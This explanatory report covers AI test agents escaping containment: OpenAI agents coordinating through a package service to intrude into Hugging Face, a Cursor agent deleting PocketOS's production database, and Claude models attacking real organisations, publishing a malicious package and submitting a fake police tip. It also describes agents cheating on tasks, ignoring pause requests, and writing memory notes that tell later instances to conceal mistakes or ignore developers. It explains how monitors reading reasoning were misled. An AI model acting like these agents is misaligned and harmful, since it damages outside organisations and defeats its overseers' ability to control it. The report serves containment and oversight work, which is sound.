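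About 700 agents joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they hoped to find material that would help with their tasks. They ran their own commands on the company's production servers, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counts more than 17,000 events in its log of the attackers' actions.

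OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents divided the work. Some looked for weaknesses, others searched for credentials, and others coordinated. They also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. Most had already obtained the answer their task required by cheating, but they believed the test would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the intrusion didn't improve their scores.

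### Agents that knew the limits

In the samples that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents frequently wrote that the intrusion was outside their task, and the investigators found none that had concluded it was an intended part of the test. Agents very rarely held back for this reason. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part, although some may have done so only briefly. One agent avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's servers because of the risk of harm, but kept using the access it had gained.

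Some agents declined. OpenAI quotes one that saw what others were doing to Hugging Face and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another asked the board whether it might email a dataset's owner to request access, and a peer rejected the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person). Some agents acted to stop a transfer of private data. OpenAI gives no count of these refusals. They show that agents could recognise the limit and act on it, but other agents continued the intrusion.

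Messages from peers could also overcome an agent's doubts. One agent paused because its task didn't authorise harm to a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Under the intersection rule for delegated permissions, the message would have given the first agent no new permissions, since the sender had no right to use those systems either. No software applied that rule, so the agent decided for itself whether the message counted as authorisation.

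Kanchi's two-agent experiments couldn't show whether agents would work together against someone else. In the OpenAI incident, hundreds of agents did. Some of them stopped working on their own tasks and looked for access or information that might help the whole group.

### What OpenAI observed and what it infers

The clearest evidence about causes comes from the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that 93% of those tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, though such tasks made up only 22% of ExploitGym (198 of 898). An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to use the board.

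OpenAI infers that agents looked for other routes because they had no honest way to succeed and rarely gave up. This is plausible, but hard tasks also keep agents running longer, which gives them more time to find the board. The figures don't separate the two effects or prove that all 198 tasks are impossible. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

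How the communication began is less certain. OpenAI trains its models with an approved collaboration tool, which lets an agent start subagents and exchange messages with them. OpenAI reviewed old training records and found rare cases in which agents had improvised a channel while this tool was turned off. Often, one agent had left a note in a shared system, for example as a reminder to itself, and another had found it and realised that the two could communicate. These agents therefore met Kemmerer's fourth condition without prior agreement.

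OpenAI also measured unauthorised communication during one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident. The overall rate stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that agents learned from the collaboration tool that working together helps and generalised this to unauthorised communication, which training then reinforced.

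The main model trained while the earlier message board existed, so it may have learned to use improvised channels because they helped it succeed. That reinforcement might explain the rise even if the collaboration tool had no effect. Training a similar model without the tool would help separate these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

OpenAI's third explanation is that agents adopted one another's goals. In the records, individual agents changed course after a peer's message, as in the "GO" example. But most agents had their own reasons to seek information about the test, so it's unclear from the records how many would have joined the intrusion anyway.

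The outside investigation doesn't settle these questions, because it didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and mainly studied the period from July 7 to July 13. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the intrusion. The investigators caught it making errors and expect that they missed others. They couldn't run the main model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. Their counts are therefore approximate, and the explanation based on training relies on OpenAI's analysis of its own records.

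### Why early sightings did not stop it

OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem weeks before the intrusion. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After the outage in July, responders found an unauthorised administrator account on the service.

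According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the board or understand the significance of the messages. They treated the incident as a takeover of one service, and the rebuild erased the board only as a side effect. This helps explain why their repairs concentrated on credentials and known flaws, but not why they hadn't heard about the earlier sightings or why staff let the June test continue. OpenAI acknowledges weaknesses in how it escalated warnings and is still reviewing its procedures.

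Responders to the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. However, OpenAI improved those monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate may not apply to other incidents.

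### Repairs to isolation

A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to the agents' activity, and it connected them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. It stopped the ExploitGym runs, cut off outbound network access from the sandboxes, and later removed the package service from that environment altogether. OpenAI's longer-term plan changes three parts of the system:

| Part | Before the incident | Planned or completed change |
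|---|---|---|
| Workload isolation | Each run had its own container, a sandbox that typically shares its host's operating system. | High-risk or untrusted code from a model must run in a virtual machine, which has its own operating system. |
| Network isolation | Many runs had no direct internet access but could reach services that did. | High-risk runs may not reach the internet even indirectly. The sandbox and the surrounding computer cluster enforce separate limits, and runs can't change them. |
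| Shared services | Many runs used one package service and one credential. | OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that high-risk runs can still reach. |

Virtual machines help protect the computers that host the agents, and network limits help protect outside companies such as Hugging Face. Neither prevents two runs from exchanging notes if both can still write to the same internal service. Keeping the runs independent therefore depends most on the changes to shared services.

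One possible channel is a cached internet service, which high-risk runs may still use for specific work. OpenAI's account doesn't specify whether separate runs share a cache. If they do, and one run can change the cache in a way that another can detect, the cache needs its own row in the matrix. Giving each run a separate cache would remove that channel but use more storage and repeat many downloads.

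OpenAI also plans to have its own models regularly attack these boundaries, because several unrelated changes can combine to open a gap. These attacks could find a channel that an auditor left out of the matrix, if the testers count a message between two runs as a failure even when neither run reaches the internet. A test for internet access alone would have missed the agents' first notes in May.

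## Keeping experimental agents away from production systems

OpenAI's agents ran commands on another company's live servers when they were supposed to be taking a test. An experimental agent is one that a company is training, testing or trying out, and its actions should not affect real users or systems. Production means the live systems and data that those users depend on. Most companies separate the two in some way, for example by giving the experimental agent a practice database. But the separation has to block every route into production, because an agent can get in through any that is left open.

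### Six things to separate

Suppose the billing company wants to try a new version of its release agent. The table lists six things that can connect the trial to production and, for each, an arrangement that looks separate but does not keep the two apart.

| What to separate | Half-separation | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The agent has its own password for staging, but an old script in the repository contains a production token. | The agent reads the script and uses the token. |
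| Data | The staging database is a separate copy, but it contains real customers' email addresses. | A test of the invoicing program sends false bills to real people. |
| Backups | The company copies the production database every night, but one account can delete both the database and the copies. | A single mistaken command removes everything. |
| Network routes | The sandbox has no internet connection, but it can reach a package service that has one. | The agent sends its requests through the service, as OpenAI's agents did. |
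| Tool addresses | The payment tool calls a practice server, but switches to the real one if the practice server is down. | A test payment charges a real card. |
| Memory | The trial agent and the live agent run on different machines but share a memory store. | The live agent retrieves a note from the trial saying that releases don't need approval. |

Removing the company's own tokens from the files may not be enough, because an agent with internet access can find other people's. *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report from Mediafax, describes a May 2026 case in which an unreleased OpenAI model looking for revenue data tried keys left exposed in public code repositories. One key worked, but the model still couldn't get the data and eventually made up the figures. The billing company can limit the harm from a stray production token by having its production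 systems refuse every connection from the trial's network, whatever credential the agent presents.

An agent's memory includes the summaries it writes for itself when its context fills up. According to Mediafax, another unreleased OpenAI model added instructions unrelated to its task to 27 of these summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages. Some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions to conceal mistakes or misbehaviour. OpenAI found such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored during that model's training, and in 0.27% during GPT-6 Astra's. A live agent should therefore start without the trial agent's summaries, even if the trial went well.

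A badly configured boundary can also cause a leak. In another of OpenAI's cases, several agents working together on a spreadsheet couldn't open one another's files because the file system was misconfigured, so they uploaded the workbook to a public website to share it. OpenAI fixed the configuration and later disabled live internet access during training.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The agent had been working on a task in staging, and the deletion happened in a few steps:

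1. The agent found an access token in a file that had nothing to do with its task.
2. The token gave much broader access than the task needed, and it worked on production.
3. The agent used the token to send one request to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.
4. The request deleted the production volume, the virtual disk that held the database.
5. The backups disappeared with the volume.

The deletion took nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, citing PocketOS founder Jer Crane, reports that customers lost reservations and new signups, and that some couldn't find the records of people who had arrived to collect their cars.

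PocketOS didn't separate credentials or tool addresses between staging and production. A staging task could read a file containing a token that worked on production, and the same interface accepted requests for both environments, so the task could delete a production volume. One request could destroy both the data and the backups. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. Backups under a different account would have let PocketOS restore the database afterwards.

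A person watching the agent could hardly have intervened within nine seconds. The provider's software would have had to prevent the loss, for example by requiring a second person's approval or by keeping deleted volumes for a few days. The agent's later confession suggests that it had been given rules against such actions, but if so, nothing enforced them.

Reports conflict on whether PocketOS got its data back, but they may describe different times. Crane's account covers the disruption after the deletion, and it would still be accurate if someone later found another copy. A later recovery wouldn't mean that the company's backups had been properly separated, because the agent's request had deleted them. Crane blames the whole industry for connecting agents to production faster than it builds protections. He had also contacted lawyers, so he was assigning responsibility as a party to a possible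 dispute.

### Claude on the open internet

PocketOS had given its agent real work, whereas Anthropic's agents were taking tests that should have had no connection to real systems. After OpenAI disclosed its incident on July 21, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

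The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a piece of secret text, called the flag. Irregular, an outside company, built the environments. The prompts described the environment to Claude as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

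| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Decided that it was in a simulation and continued |
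| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest to complete its task. It needed a PyPI account to publish a package, and the account required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It couldn't find money for a phone number, so it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

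In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. The models had been given false information about their situation, and arguably it was reasonable for them to believe it. Anthropic was also encouraged that its newest model, the internal one, had stopped.

By September 9, Anthropic had changed this assessment. It had widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and confirmed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic had also studied the first three incidents more closely and found two problems with the models' conduct. These were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness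 to keep pursuing a task when this could do harm. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

Anthropic mainly studied the models' actions and written reasoning, but it also used techniques such as resampling, in which researchers restarted a model from a point in the original run, edited what it could see, and checked whether its actions changed. When they made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it wasn't in a simulation, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown single results from the run without the preceding context, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. This suggests that the evidence was clear enough to recognise and that the model discounted it while working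 on the task.

The other two models gave different results. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model, whose decision to stop had seemed encouraging in July, continued the attack in most of its reruns, so its earlier restraint may have been luck.

The two accounts are compatible. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed. The September findings show that the models' own judgement was a poor safeguard once that isolation had failed. The false statement in the prompt probably made the safeguard weaker, because it gave the models a reason to treat every real system as part of the exercise.

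Anthropic then recreated parts of the incidents in simulation to compare its models. In a capture-the-flag task, an automated tester looked for severely harmful actions, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system. In coding tasks, it looked for attempts to leave the sandbox.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
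|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer models did better than Claude Mythos 5, but the rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use. The tester was trying to provoke harmful actions. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had also correctly concluded that at least part of the environment was fake.

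### Anthropic's changes and the October report

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published between the July and September accounts, says the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Outside testers who run Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now check the sandbox before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and confirm that each task can be solved. A live monitor must end any run that goes outside its stated scope.

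Developers should also write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". The first sentence still applies if the sandbox leaks. The second becomes false, and a model that believes it may conclude that the internet it has found is simulated.

In October, Anthropic reported further cases in which Claude had acted on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before finally submitting a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's analysis tool, found a flaw in the server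 and used the flaw to run its own commands on that server.

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police page that requested information about an unsolved homicide. On July 18, it submitted a tip from an invented witness. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. A rule that blocked all submissions except those on an approved list would have stopped the tip. Anthropic didn't discover the tip until September 28. The police had marked it as spam, but they called the delay in finding and reporting it unacceptable.

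Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It describes most of them as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This removes the route the agents used, but Anthropic can no longer use those evaluations to see how its models behave on live websites.

### Why test agents can be more dangerous than released ones

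Testing an AI agent can harm people outside the company, even though companies usually test products before release to protect them. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares this to a new airplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers.

Part of the danger comes from deliberately removing safeguards. Anthropic's released models run with classifiers, programs that detect and block hacking attempts. When Anthropic applied these classifiers to the three main incidents, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, on the instructions for the exercise. They would have prevented the attacks but also ended the test before it could measure anything. A company that wants to measure how well a model can hack therefore has to turn off such safeguards and rely more on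 the sandbox.

The tests also encourage behaviour that makes an escape more likely. Anthropic points out that hacking exercises reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that companies run them many thousands of times. With that many runs, even a rare failure is likely to happen at least once. OpenAI also let some of its agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and those agents used the message board more often.

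After its incident, OpenAI built a new evaluation to measure how much its normal product setup would have helped. The evaluation measures how often a model tries to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym, the hacking test from the incident. According to OpenAI's blog post, the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt can reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. The technical report gives the same figure for ChatGPT in one passage. In another, it says that the production harness and prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding product, can reduce the rate to less than one percent of the baseline. The two reductions are equivalent, so OpenAI may have tested both products or named the wrong one in one passage.

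The baseline was the simpler prompts that OpenAI uses to test research models. OpenAI calls the Codex experiments preliminary and gives neither the number of runs nor the original rate. It also changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show which mattered. If the original rate had been 50%, a 100-fold reduction would leave 0.5%, or about five agents in 1,000. That could still be too many when agents share what they find, as OpenAI's did.

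The finding also limits what a company can learn about a product from a test, because a result from one setup may not apply to another if the harness and prompt can change an agent's behaviour this much. Testing without safeguards shows what a model could do, but a test in the production setup gives better evidence of what customers will encounter.

Monitoring is easier to keep during a test because a monitor can detect actions outside the exercise without blocking the exercise. OpenAI used monitors to read models' reasoning during much of its training and internal coding, but did not run them on the evaluations in the incident. It now requires them for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

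A model's reasoning can mislead such monitors. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Claude Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the internal model's incident, however, the monitor detected the attack only because the model had written that it had done harm, and the actions alone triggered no alert. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises an alert.

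### Realism and containment

A sandbox is safest when it contains nothing real, but a model may then recognise that it's in a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is concerned models may detect tests more often than researchers realise and change their behaviour. OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next.

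An unrealistic test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, because a model that recognises a test may behave better or worse in it. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how a test works respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Similarly, in Anthropic's simulations, models behaved worst after deciding that nothing was real. In OpenAI's study, models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for ranking models even though the rates they measured didn't match those in production.

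Realistic details in a test make an escape more harmful. One of Anthropic's fictional companies had the same name as a real one, so when the sandbox leaked, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. Internet standards reserve addresses ending in ".test", which never lead to a public website. Using one would have prevented the mix-up, but it would have given the model a strong hint that the target was invented.

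A company can fill a sandbox with realistic content without connecting it to anything outside. For example, it can record thousands of real web pages and serve the copies from inside the sandbox. This works for tasks that involve reading, but it works less well when an agent needs a page that nobody recorded or when a website has to respond to what the agent sends.

For those tasks, the alternative is a live connection. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet in one of its own tests, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. Anthropic's rules for outside testers make isolation the default. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester must first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. Even a connection that only fetches pages carries some risk, because an agent can put private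 data in the address it requests.

Whether a live connection is worth the risk depends on what the company wants to learn. Tests of hacking ability involve the most dangerous agents and can usually use invented targets, so the case for live access is weak. Tests of how an agent handles ordinary websites gain more from live access and can run with the production safeguards on, but the October cases show that they still need software that blocks submissions and other changes.

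### The release agent from trial to live use

The billing company eventually has to connect its release agent to production, because the agent's job is to deploy software. It can do this in stages, making the agent's environment slightly more realistic only after a check has passed.

| Stage | What the agent can reach | Check before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed sandbox | An invented repository and simulated databases, with no outside connection | Attempts to get out from inside the sandbox all fail. The agent completes the solvable tasks, and stops and reports when a task is impossible. |
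| 2. Staging | The staging system, through a credential that works nowhere else | The agent completes 300 trial releases without acting outside its scope, and restores the previous version after every failed one. |
| 3. Shadow use | Real release requests, which it can read. Software records the actions it proposes but doesn't run them. | An engineer finds no unsafe proposal among those recorded. The company restores its database from a backup that the agent's future account can't delete. |
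| 4. Approved releases | Production, for one change at a time, after an engineer approves the exact command | The engineer has had to reject no command for exceeding the agent's scope. A planted violation triggers the monitor and stops the run. |
| 5. Limited release | Low-risk changes for a small share of customers, without individual approval | Failures and reversals are no more common than when engineers did the work. |
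| 6. Normal use | Every change that the reviewer has approved | The monitor and the limits on permissions stay in place. |

At each stage the company issues a new credential, cancels the old one and clears the agent's memory. If the agent kept its staging credential, for instance, a later mistake could damage the system the company uses to test the next version.

Impossible tasks belong in a sealed sandbox, where an agent that looks for a workaround can't reach real systems. Anthropic has added an impossible task to the tests it runs before releasing a model. The company first has to confirm that the other tasks are solvable, so it can tell which failures are the agent's fault.

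The 300 trial releases in stage 2 give a limited assurance. If an agent completes n independent runs without a violation, the true rate of violations could still be as high as

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95% confidence. For 300 runs this is about 1%. A company that deploys 20 changes a day could therefore still see one violation every five days. The calculation also assumes that production resembles staging, which the agent's first real deployment may disprove. This is why the later stages limit how much one violation can damage instead of relying on a clean record.

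Shadow use gives the agent realistic requests without letting it act on them, so engineers can't see how it responds to the results of its own actions. If a proposed deployment would have failed, the agent never sees the error or has to choose what to do next. Engineers need to watch how the agent handles failures in stage 4, when it first encounters real ones.

OpenAI's comparison of harnesses suggests two more precautions. From stage 2 onward, the company should use the harness and prompt it plans to use in production. If it later changes the model, the harness or the prompt, it should send the agent back to stage 1. The second trial can be shorter if the change is small, but the old results are weak evidence about the new combination.

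### The European inquiries

European Union regulators are now asking how AI companies contain their test agents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the European Commission's AI Office some documents. According to Euronews, whose reporting the article follows, the office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information in October. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The security questions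 include whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the plans, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission also asked the companies whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

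The main legal dispute is over the Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that it prevents the Commission from acting on these incidents, because both companies' agents were taking part in tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the Commission could instead treat the incidents as evidence that the companies had violated the Act by failing to assess risks properly during their internal research.

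The exemption may also fit some of the models better than others. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the intrusion into Hugging Face, so its tests look more like pure research. Anthropic ran its tests as a regular part of preparing models for release to customers, which makes them harder to separate from the business that the Act regulates. A broad reading of the exemption would protect ordinary research from regulation, but it would also leave agents largely outside the Act during the period when companies most often turn their safeguards off.

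*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had not yet opened a formal investigation of either company, so the reach of the exemption remains untested.
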